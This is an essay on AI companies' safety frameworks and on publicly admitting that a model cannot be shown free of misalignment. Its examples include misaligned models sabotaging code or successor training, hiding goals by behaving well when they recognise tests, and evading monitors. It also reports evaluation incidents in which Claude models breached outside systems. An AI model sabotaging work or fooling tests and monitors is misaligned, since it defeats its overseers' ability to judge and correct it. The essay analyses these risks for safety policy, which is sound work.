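# Declaring publicly that an AI alignment standard cannot be met

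## Conditional commitments and the duty to argue that a model is safe

A declaration of inability is a public statement by an AI developer that it cannot make the safety argument its own standard requires. The argument concerns misalignment, which occurs when a model has goals or dispositions that its developer did not intend and would reject. For example, a model would be misaligned if training accidentally left it disposed to resist changes to itself, and it therefore quietly weakened the test software it was helping its company write. Since 2023, the leading developers have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks from their models. In some of these, they have promised to argue that misalignment will not lead to catastrophe, or recommended that the whole industry do so.

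### If-then commitments

The frameworks began as sets of if-then commitments, also called conditional commitments. The developer promises that if a model reaches a stated level of capability, called the capability threshold, stated safeguards will be in place. If they are not, the developer promises to delay the model.

Biological weapons are the simplest example. If a developer finds that its new model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and release a dangerous pathogen, then it holds the model back until a set of protections is ready. These are filters that block the relevant requests, vetting for the few researchers who get an exemption, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run without any filter). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains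 a very similar threshold and lists similar protections beside it.

Conditional commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about the danger can accept the same promise, since its most demanding requirements apply only if the specified capability appears. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar, and they trace parts of the regulation in California, New York and the European Union to these frameworks. Conditional commitments still have support. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety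 and security, as WPXI reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

### Why misalignment calls for an argument

In the weapons example, the danger comes from a person outside the company, so the developer can test its protections by hiring skilled attackers, seeing how often they get past the filters, fixing the weaknesses and testing again. The result is imperfect, but a list of required protections makes sense because everyone knows roughly what the protections are for and how to tell whether they work.

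With misalignment, the possible adversary is the model itself. Developers have no standard control that removes an unwanted goal, and good behaviour in tests is ambiguous evidence, because a model with a hidden goal might behave well precisely when it recognises a test (researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness). Models also now do much of the work inside AI companies. Anthropic points out that this gives them the opportunity to manipulate how the company trains their successors and the evidence people use to judge whether the models are safe.

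So the "then" part has to be something like "show that the risk is low, using whatever mix of measures and evidence does show it", rather than "install the following filter". Anthropic now prefers this approach for future thresholds in general, including those for weapons. In an appendix to version 3.4, it calls specific lists of controls for future capabilities "overly rigid" and says it would rather specify what sort of argument a developer should make. It also acknowledges a drawback, that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. An outsider also needs more expertise to judge an argument than to check a list of controls item by item.

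An affirmative case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a model's misalignment is acceptably low. It is related to the "safety case" that engineers prepare for hazardous installations such as nuclear plants. The word "affirmative" indicates that the burden of proof is on whoever claims the model is safe.

Suppose a developer has run every test it can think of and found no sign of a hidden goal, but its tests are too weak to have found one. The model goes ahead if critics must show that it is unsafe, but not if the developer must show that it is safe, because the evidence establishes neither. A developer can therefore fail to make an affirmative case without anyone having discovered anything wrong with the model. This is the ordinary way to imagine one coming to declare that it cannot meet the standard.

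Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives an idea of what an argument about misalignment looks like in practice. Its core is a series of eight claims. The company argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it already knows about has a low expected harm, and that severe misalignment which runs through a model's behaviour without anyone having noticed is very unlikely. It supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment in four ways:

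- its experience with earlier Anthropic models;
- its experience with training processes that it designed adversarially;
- the particular training that the models in question went through;
- the results of its alignment assessment.

Other claims concern misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the chance that safeguards would limit the damage, and whether Anthropic has thought of the right threats.

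Anthropic calls unnoticed pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" overall, but it rates two of the four supports for that conclusion as making it only "somewhat unlikely". If the misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks the resulting harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. An argument like this could weaken gradually as models improved, and it would be hard to identify the point at which it stopped being strong. The failure of a filter is easier to identify, because attackers either have or have not broken it.

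### Anthropic's standard, from promise to recommendation

Anthropic first wrote the duty to argue about misalignment into version 2 of its RSP, which took effect in October 2024. That version added a threshold for models that significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 the company split this threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The higher level, AI R&D-5, was for models that could dramatically accelerate the scaling of AI systems.

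Anthropic would have to make an affirmative case for a model that reached the AI R&D-4 capability threshold. In an update of 10 February 2026 on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) said this meant identifying the most immediate and relevant risks from models that pursue misaligned goals, and explaining how it had mitigated them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a broader public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. Together, these commitments implied that Anthropic would have to delay any model for which it could not make the case.

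In the same 10 February update, Anthropic said it had determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had therefore decided to publish a sabotage risk report for the model anyway.

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic released version 3.0, a complete rewrite. It justified the change mainly by the difficulty of one company holding back while others press on. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic no longer commits to producing an affirmative case, and it removed the language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. The new version instead recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" at certain thresholds. An amendment in April clarified that the company may still pause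 if it thinks fit, which is much weaker than a commitment to pause.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, has a threshold specifically for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. It applies to models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge, so that catastrophic sabotage becomes plausible. At that point, Anthropic writes, any company at the frontier "should make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage", meaning sabotage "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". The argument may start out simple and rely on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the argument to draw on internal restrictions, code review, monitoring, tests of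 whether the model could sabotage something undetected, and evidence that the model has no propensity to deceive or manipulate.

On paper, the new standard is in one respect more demanding than the old one. An honest and complete account of how a company has mitigated the most immediate risks could still leave a good deal of risk, whereas a strong argument that catastrophic sabotage will not happen could not. But the new standard is phrased as what a frontier developer "should" do. In the neighbouring column, on its own plans, Anthropic undertakes to describe its models' capabilities, propensities, monitoring and overall risk in its Risk Reports. It says it expects to keep meeting the industry standard but cannot guarantee this, since the technology may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. That is a fair reason for withholding a guarantee, but it is also the situation in which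 the argument would matter most. A binding duty to delay remains only in a narrower form that depends on what competitors are doing.

The standard is stricter at a second threshold, for automated research and development. The recommendation at this threshold is to argue that nobody has trained the models with dangerous goals, deliberately or by accident, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own. Anthropic wants very high standards of evidence because AI systems may by then be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessment and could have tampered with it.

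The company will treat this threshold as met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the baseline rate, with automation plausibly a large part of the cause and further acceleration likely. If computing power for training and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, what Anthropic calls effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling that rate means two years' growth in one, or a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

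Applying that definition takes a lot of judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August report with access to non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports the filing and notes that the latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was then still the August report, so version 3.4 appears to have been in force when Anthropic made that determination.

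### Other companies' risk, and other companies' rules

The rewrite depended on a distinction between two measures of risk. Absolute risk is the risk a developer's models pose, regardless of what other developers do. Marginal risk is the risk those models add to what other developers' models already pose. A model can be dangerous in absolute terms but add very little risk if three rivals have already released equally dangerous models.

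An escape clause lets a developer set a commitment aside when rivals do not keep a similar one. Anthropic's earlier policies had one in a footnote. Williams and Freund recount that the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2 widened it to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards while pressing the US government to act. The promise of an affirmative case was therefore not quite as firm as many readers thought.

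OpenAI and Google DeepMind have approached misalignment differently, to judge by the frameworks they published in 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in a tracked area. For a misaligned model, it listed kinds of claims that could support a finding that the safeguards were sufficient, such as that the model could not do the harm on its own or that the surrounding system would stop it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. This framework too had an escape clause, under which OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

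In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. It proposed watching for models that reason about means and ends well enough to undermine human control, and suggested automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning as a first response. For models that can reason in ways humans cannot monitor, it left further measures to future research.

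These frameworks cover how a developer might meet the standard in far more detail than what it should do if it falls short. OpenAI's halt is a definite consequence, but it depends on whether the company has specified safeguards for a level of capability. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it believes it meets the industry standard, but imposes no general duty to stop if it does not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expresses the belief that AI can be built safely and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But a company could believe indefinitely that safe AI is possible and still have no strong argument that the model it is training now is safe. Nobody has specified what the company should tell the public in that case.

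## What a declaration of inability says

Suppose a developer uses its new model to write most of its code, including the code that trains the next model. Its policy asks for a strong argument that the model will not sabotage this work. After several months of study, the company might announce any of these conclusions:

- "We have shown that the risk is low."
- "We cannot show that the risk is low."
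- "We cannot show that the risk is low, and no method we know of could."
- "We have shown that the risk is high."

The two statements that begin with "we cannot" are declarations of inability. Declaring inability is different from admitting that the risk is high.

### What each conclusion implies

Developers have so far mostly announced low risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would take misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". But in May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey about model use that, given its sample size and framing, provided little evidence about the overall risk.

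If a developer says "we cannot show that the risk is low", the model is probably quite capable, since the developer of a weak model could point to what it is unable to do. But a developer could say the same about a harmless model or a treacherous one, so the statement is not evidence of whether the model has a hidden goal.

We also learn little about the state of the science from a declaration of inability. The company's evidence was not good enough when it made the announcement, but that may be because the company started late or because its reviewers found a mistake that will take a month to fix.

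Adding "and no method we know of could" turns the announcement into a claim about the whole field. The company is then saying that it could spend far more time and money on the known methods and still fall short. This claim is harder to support, because the company has to explain what is wrong with each alternative. The claim could also be mistaken, since a university group or a competitor might have a technique the company has never heard of.

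Information security already has a claim of this kind. When Anthropic explained the 2026 rewrite of its policy, it quoted a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights. RAND defined a level of security meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, and called reaching it "currently not possible". RAND was judging the available defences, so the claim applied to every AI company.

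To show that the risk is high, a developer needs positive evidence of danger. For example, it might catch the model corrupting its successor's training data, retrain the model, and catch the model doing the same thing again.

Failing to show that a risk is low is very different from showing that it is high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model causes a catastrophe. If a sceptical reading of the evidence puts the chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 5,000, the company has shown that the risk is low. If the range is 1 in 50 to 1 in 5, it has shown that the risk is high. If the range is 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50, it has shown neither. Its staff may still think, as a best guess, that the model is fine, and they can say so in the declaration without contradicting themselves. Real evidence about misalignment rarely gives such a neat range, and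 experts would argue about both ends of it.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic calls this middle position a "zone of ambiguity", where the evidence doesn't support a strong argument either that risk is low or that it is high. Its example is whether a model could significantly help people with only basic scientific training with biological weapons.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, which it calls ASL-3, including filters that block requests related to such weapons. It said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time required the protections if a model had either reached the threshold or not yet been shown to be far enough below it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model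 is risky". Anthropic felt only that the model was close enough that it could not rule the risk out, and it might relax the protections if later tests were reassuring.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) shows that the evidence at that point was suggestive but incomplete. Within a year, Claude went from doing worse than leading experts on a virology troubleshooting test to comfortably beating them. In another experiment, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who could use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards wrote much better plans than those who had only the internet. But writing a good plan does not show that someone could carry it out in a laboratory. Anthropic's own laboratory evidence was a 2024 pilot with eight participants, in which Claude made no visible difference and everyone did surprisingly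 well.

So Anthropic helped to pay for a bigger laboratory study. Its February 2026 post mentions "an extensive wet-lab trial" without naming it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) very likely describes the same trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work through tasks that model how someone would build a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers.

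Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, so the models didn't help on that measure. But the group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the fact, and their best estimate was that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

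The trial gave an ambiguous result, yet it cost $1.9 million and took the full attention of four people for over a year, according to a post about its lessons from METR (2026). Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial still had some value, since it surprised most experts and several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. But those estimates concerned the models of mid-2025, and the trial may have understated what even those models could do, because 40% of participants never uploaded an image to get help with a failing experiment.

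In February 2026, nine months after switching on the protections, Anthropic wrote that it could still make neither argument. It added that, because it was uncertain, it had only "a weak external case" for asking other companies and governments to act.

Part of the question has since been settled as models have improved. Anthropic said it would treat Mythos 5 as able to help someone produce a known weapon. It judged that Mythos 5.1 does have this ability, though it held its overall judgement on such weapons "with some uncertainty". Meanwhile, a similar doubt had appeared about novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop them, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models.

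The May 2025 announcement was not quite a declaration of inability. Anthropic could no longer base its case for low risk on the model being unable to help, so it argued instead that filters would stop the model from helping. A developer worried about misalignment may have no second argument ready. Its evidence is also harder to interpret because, unlike a student in a laboratory trial, a misaligned model has a motive to mislead the people running the test.

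### Why more testing may not be enough

A company that cannot yet show that its model's risk is low might hope to do so by testing the model more. Simple arithmetic shows how much this could help.

Suppose it gives the model *n* separate opportunities to sabotage something, and the model never does. If the model's true rate of sabotage is *p*, the chance of seeing *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, the highest rate still compatible with the clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

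(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

After 300 clean trials, the company can say the failure rate is probably below 1%. To say it is probably below one in a million, the company needs about three million clean trials. If the model fails once in *n* trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the company needs about 4.7 million trials.

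Anthropic's policy calls for a "strong argument" and sets no numerical limit, so one in a million is only an illustration, and not an especially strict one. A model that handles ten million sensitive tasks a year and fails at that rate would sabotage ten of them. If people then use the model a thousand times as often as the company tested it, a test record with no failures is compatible with about 3,000 failures in use.

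Three million trials might be affordable. At $1 each, they would cost $3 million, not vastly more than the biology study. At $100 each, for long tasks in a realistic copy of the company's systems, they would cost $300 million. The more serious problem is that the formula's assumptions are probably false for a capable model.

The bound assumes the trials are independent. Suppose the three million trials consist of 1,000 small variations on each of 3,000 scenarios, and the model's behaviour depends only on the scenario. Then the company has effectively run 3,000 trials, and the bound is one in a thousand.

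Real failures do cluster like this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. All four incidents occurred in evaluations built by the same partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful failure rate, because almost none of those transcripts put a model in the same situation. A company could have read millions of the others and learned nothing about this one. The formula also works only if someone notices every failure, and an earlier, narrower search by Anthropic had missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident.

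Evaluation awareness weakens the bound more. Suppose the model recognises a fraction *r* of the tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the remaining tests are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, so the bound becomes 3/((1 − *r*)*n*). If the model recognises 90% of three million tests, only 300,000 count, and the bound is one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound, because the model could sabotage every real task and still have a perfect test record.

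The company does not know *r* either. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test, and researchers can exclude those transcripts. But Anthropic warns on its Alignment Science blog that a lack of such remarks is "far from enough to confidently rule out subtler forms" of awareness. The most informative tests may also be the easiest to recognise, since a chance to do something catastrophic without being caught is rare in ordinary work and likely to look staged.

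Even a model that never recognised a test would cause trouble if people used it in new ways. According to the same post, simulated deployments are never perfect copies of real ones, and after release people connect the model to new tools, set it longer tasks and give it more permissions. If 1% of its work is of a kind the company never tested, and it fails there one time in a thousand, its overall failure rate is at least one in 100,000. That is ten times the supposed limit, and running more of the old tests would never reveal it.

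An affirmative case may still be possible, because a developer can combine tests with other evidence. If a monitoring system caught 99 of every 100 sabotage attempts, the model would need a failure rate of only one in 10,000 to bring uncaught sabotage down to one in a million, and 30,000 clean trials would be enough to support that. But this works only if the monitor misses attempts at random, and a clever model would presumably choose attempts it expected the monitor to miss. Evidence from inside the model might also help, if researchers could show that their methods reliably find hidden goals. A company that says "no method we know of could" therefore has to explain why these other approaches fail, because the arithmetic covers only one approach.

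### What a useful declaration contains

A bare announcement that a company cannot meet its standard would leave readers guessing about nearly everything that matters. To be useful, the declaration should include:

- The standard, in its exact words, and the model and uses it applies to. "We are not yet satisfied with the model's safety" could mean almost anything.
- The step of the argument that fails. The company with the coding model might be confident that it would catch crude sabotage, but unable to rule out sabotage spread across hundreds of harmless-looking changes.
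- The evidence the company looked for. This includes tests that came back clean and tests it decided not to run, so that readers can tell a thorough search from a token one.
- Whether the obstacle is time or method. "We need four more months" is a different problem from "more trials would not help, because we cannot tell whether the model recognises them".
- What the company will do with the model meanwhile. It might stop training, withhold the model from customers, take away its access to the training code, or carry on as before and explain why.
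- What would change the verdict. A technique that reliably exposed hidden goals planted in test models might let the company make its case after all. A confirmed attempt at serious sabotage might show that the risk is high.

The easiest of these points to fudge is probably whether the obstacle is time or method. "We need more time" sounds responsible but commits the company to little unless the company also gives a date and lists the work it expects to finish by then. If the date passes and the argument still fails, readers have some reason to suspect that the problem was the method.

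The developer also needs to state its plans for the model separately, because readers cannot infer them from the rest of the declaration. It could admit that it cannot show the risk is low and still keep selling the model.

A reasonable objection to publishing all this is that a precise account of which sabotage the company would miss could help an attacker, or a future model that comes across it in its training data. The company could describe the failing step in general terms and share the details only with people it trusts to check them, but it would still have to say publicly that the step fails.

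### What Anthropic has promised to report

Anthropic has already promised some of this in its Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, sections 3.2 to 3.4), which sets out what goes into its Risk Reports and who approves them.

In section 3.2, Anthropic says it will acknowledge when it views certain models "as posing significant risks in absolute terms", even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. This stops it from using competitors' equally dangerous models as a reason to stay silent about its own. But the promise applies only once Anthropic views the risk as significant, and a company in the zone of ambiguity may honestly not hold that view.

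Section 3.3 comes much closer to a declaration of inability. For each threat, Anthropic must analyse the risk that remains after its protections. It must also discuss whether it believes it has crossed the thresholds in its recommendations for the industry and, "as relevant", whether it believes it is meeting the corresponding standards. Anthropic would be declaring inability if it wrote in a Risk Report that it was not meeting the misalignment standard because it could not make a strong argument against catastrophic sabotage.

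The same section covers several of the other items on the list. Anthropic has to present its evidence about the models' capabilities and behaviour, explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and outline how it will keep monitoring and reducing those risks. It does not have to say which step of an argument failed, whether any known method could fix it, or what would change its mind. A reader could learn that Anthropic falls short of the standard without knowing whether to expect a solution next quarter or in ten years.

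Further duties apply if Anthropic determines that systems like its own are imposing a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution is small. It must then describe how its models and protections compare with its competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. These duties too apply only if Anthropic finds that the risk is high, not if it merely cannot show that the risk is low.

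Under Section 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, normally make the final decision. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that can elect some board members. If the decision to go ahead relies heavily on an argument about marginal risk, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

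That extra check depends on the reason Anthropic gives for proceeding, not on whether it has met the standard. For example, Anthropic could report that it cannot make a strong argument about sabotage but is going ahead because the benefits are large and it thinks the risk is probably small. If competitors played no major part in that reasoning, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve the report themselves.

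## The argument that the admission is a commitment's most valuable output

A company's admission that it cannot meet a conditional commitment might be worth more than the safeguards it did put in place, even though the admission looks like a failure. If a leading developer announced that it could not show its model to be safe from misalignment, everyone else would learn something important that they had no other good way of finding out.

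### The premises

Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. The developer knows more about its own model than anyone else does.
2. Whether anyone can show that such a model is aligned matters to everyone, including people who never use it.
3. If one company pauses, or adds a safeguard to its own models, the total risk falls only a little, because the other companies carry on.
4. If outsiders learned that the company could not meet the standard, some of them would act in ways that reduce the risk from all developers.
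5. So this public knowledge may be worth more than any safeguard the company could add alone.

The claim about the developer's knowledge is mostly right. The developer trained the model, has versions that nobody outside has seen, and can read the logs of what the model did on its systems. Its advantage is smaller if it says that no known method could make the case that a model meets the standard.

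The second premise is also fairly safe. A catastrophe would also harm people who aren't the company's customers. And because the leading developers train their models in broadly similar ways, one company's failure to make the argument is a reason to ask whether the others can.

People disagree more about what one company can achieve alone. Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, thought that even a pause on large training runs across the whole West would have an ambiguous effect on catastrophic risk unless the production of new computing hardware stopped too. His reasons were that developers could use the extra hardware to catch up quickly afterwards, and that some of the work would move to countries with laxer rules. A pause by a single company would presumably achieve less. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance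 safety cases*, expects that a company would have to pause for many years before it could make a very strong safety case, and would drop out of the race. He thinks a relatively responsible company often shouldn't pause, since it could use its more powerful models to reduce the risks that other companies create.

Some invented numbers show how the argument depends on how others react. Suppose five companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total of about 5%. If one of them adds a safeguard that halves its own risk, the total falls to 4.5%. If it stops altogether and the others don't change, the total falls to 4%. But a rule that halved every company's risk would cut the total to 2.5%.

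The safeguard removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, and the rule removes 2.5. To match the safeguard, a declaration would have to make the rule 20 percentage points more likely, because 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. If the rule and the safeguard cut risk by the same fraction, the declaration is worth more than the safeguard only if it raises the chance of the rule by more than the company's share of the total risk.

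A company responsible for 2% of the total risk would need to raise that chance by only two percentage points, but one so far ahead that it accounts for 60% would need to raise it by 60 points, and would probably do more good by fixing its own model. This is a problem for the argument, because the company furthest ahead is likely to be the first that has to ask whether it can meet the standard.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, that other people would act on the admission. Even if the first three premises are true, the declaration will not reduce the risk unless others act differently. It could even increase the risk by encouraging less careful rivals.

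A company can both add the safeguard and publish the declaration. The comparison matters mainly when people are deciding what to ask of companies, for example whether to accept a looser list of safeguards in exchange for a firm duty to admit falling short.

### Who has said something like this

Nobody seems to have argued that the admission is the most valuable thing a commitment can produce, but several people and organisations made weaker claims, mostly in 2023.

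Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* comes closest to making this argument. It came out on 8 March 2023, six months before the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, and describes three kinds of future. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are already largely enough to align advanced AI. In the intermediate one, alignment is achievable but takes a great deal of work. In the pessimistic one, it is essentially impossible. Anthropic said its role in that case would be to provide as much evidence as possible that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe, and "to sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

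Anthropic expected its research to serve this purpose too. It was working on techniques for making AI safer and on ways to measure how safe an AI system is. If alignment turned out to be nearly impossible, the failure of the techniques would be an important sign of that, and the measurements would help convince other people. Anthropic said it would then "desperately" need this research to build "a very strong case for halting" the development of advanced AI.

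Anthropic once treated a public admission of failure as its most important job, but only for one of the three futures. It also had in mind much stronger evidence than a declaration of inability requires. It warned that the worst futures might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist.

On 26 September 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, an introduction to the idea. It addresses the worry that careful developers will slow down while careless ones rush ahead. METR suggested an escape clause for a developer that believed the risks from others' continued scaling were unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. In some scenarios, that developer might continue to scale up its own models while still working with governments on limits that would apply to every developer,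 including itself.

In return, METR wanted the developer to tell its employees, its board and state authorities explicitly that it was invoking the clause and that "their scaling is no longer safe". The developer should also make clear that AI systems, including its own, posed immediate catastrophic risks, and be accountable for deciding to proceed.

This admission differs from a declaration of inability in two ways. METR's list of people to tell does not mention the general public, and the developer has to say that the risk is high, which it may be unable to support if the evidence is ambiguous. METR also treated the admission as something developers would want to avoid. It argued that even a policy with an escape clause would make companies prioritise protective measures, to avoid having to say openly that they were going ahead with dangerous AI.

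Anthropic used softer language in its own clause of this sort. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the version 2 text, under which Anthropic would "acknowledge the overall level of risk posed by AI systems (including its own)". A company could do that without using METR's phrase "no longer safe".

Others wanted developers to be open about their position for more general reasons. Christiano thought it was good for developers to claim explicitly that they are acting responsibly, and to be open to pushback when they cannot defend the claim. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* notes that the leaders of the big companies already admit they do not know how to build safe, aligned artificial general intelligence, and argues that they should explain why they are trying anyway.

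The most recent version of the argument is also the mildest. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it hoped that using its Risk Reports to publicise where it fell short of its own recommendations "could help contribute to public awareness" and so to better policy later. It presented this as one possible benefit of a reporting system, whereas in 2023 it had talked about sounding an alarm.

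### Other views of what commitments are for

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, and later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of its policy. He says these policies originally had three goals: to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build common knowledge about the risks and what might reduce them.

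Karnofsky and Anthropic both think the first goal has had successes. Anthropic credits its policy with its progress on filters against weapons-related requests. Karnofsky says this took the cooperation of many teams with other priorities, and he doubts the company would have reached the same level of protection without something very like the policy. Someone who values commitments for this reason will see a declaration of inability as a sign that the commitment has stopped working.

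The prospect of an embarrassing declaration could still motivate people to do the work, as METR hoped. But Karnofsky found that targets motivate people best when they are ambitious and achievable, as the filters were. The requirements for much more capable models were so far out of reach that staff could either gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. If a strong argument about misalignment is similarly out of reach, the commitment won't force much useful work, and the admission might be the main benefit left.

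A declaration helps less with the second goal. In Karnofsky's experience, it is much easier to get regulators to require what companies already do than what nobody does yet. A company that reports failing to make the argument gives regulators no working practice to require, though it may show them which part of the argument needs attention.

The admission mainly serves the third goal, common knowledge, which means that people know something and also know that others know it. Many AI researchers may already think that nobody can prove a very capable model is aligned, and executives have said similar things in general terms. A declaration would tie this general doubt to a particular model, a particular standard and the company selling the model. A legislator could then ask other developers whether they can do better, without first having to persuade anyone that the problem is real.

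Anthropic had a similar plan. When a model reached an important threshold, the company would use its evidence to urge other companies and governments to act. In 2026 it reported that this had mostly failed because of the zone of ambiguity.

Others thought the main purpose of these policies was to make companies pause. According to Mowshowitz, many people who were worried about extinction saw them as a compromise, in which companies could go ahead for the time being because they had said when they would stop. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, telling a critic of the original policy that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

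Someone who accepted that compromise would see a declaration followed by more training as a broken promise, even with an explanation. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its commitments, but still wants it to face consequences for breaking them.

Karnofsky says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he hoped that the broad appeal of conditional pausing would lead to regulation. But it is easy to see why readers thought a voluntary pause was a core goal. In the same document that contained the escape clause, METR asked whether a developer was prepared to pause if it could not improve its protections quickly, and said that a policy might even commit to an indefinite pause if adequate protection needed major advances in basic science.

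This disagreement bears on the third premise. If other companies would follow one that paused, or governments would step in, a pause would reduce the risk by far more than the one percentage point in the example above. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal and could have prompted collective action. They do not expect the same reaction to a report that calls the risk unacceptably high and still justifies deployment. But on their account too, much of the benefit of a pause comes from what other people learn from it.

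### Would anyone act on it?

Karnofsky doubts that an admission would achieve much. In a political climate like that of early 2026, he expects that if a company invoked its escape clause, nobody would become concerned or act. Other developers would learn that they can drop a commitment once it becomes inconvenient. If the company also slowed down alone, he thinks most people would see it as crying wolf. Its rivals would feel encouraged, and might find it easier to raise money and hire.

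Karnofsky bases this mostly on the zone of ambiguity, a long period in which he expects companies to be unable to show that the risk is low but also unable to persuade many people that it is high. METR's clause relied on companies crossing a recognisable line, early enough to prevent serious harm and late enough for their warnings to convince people. He now thinks it was a mistake to expect a line like that.

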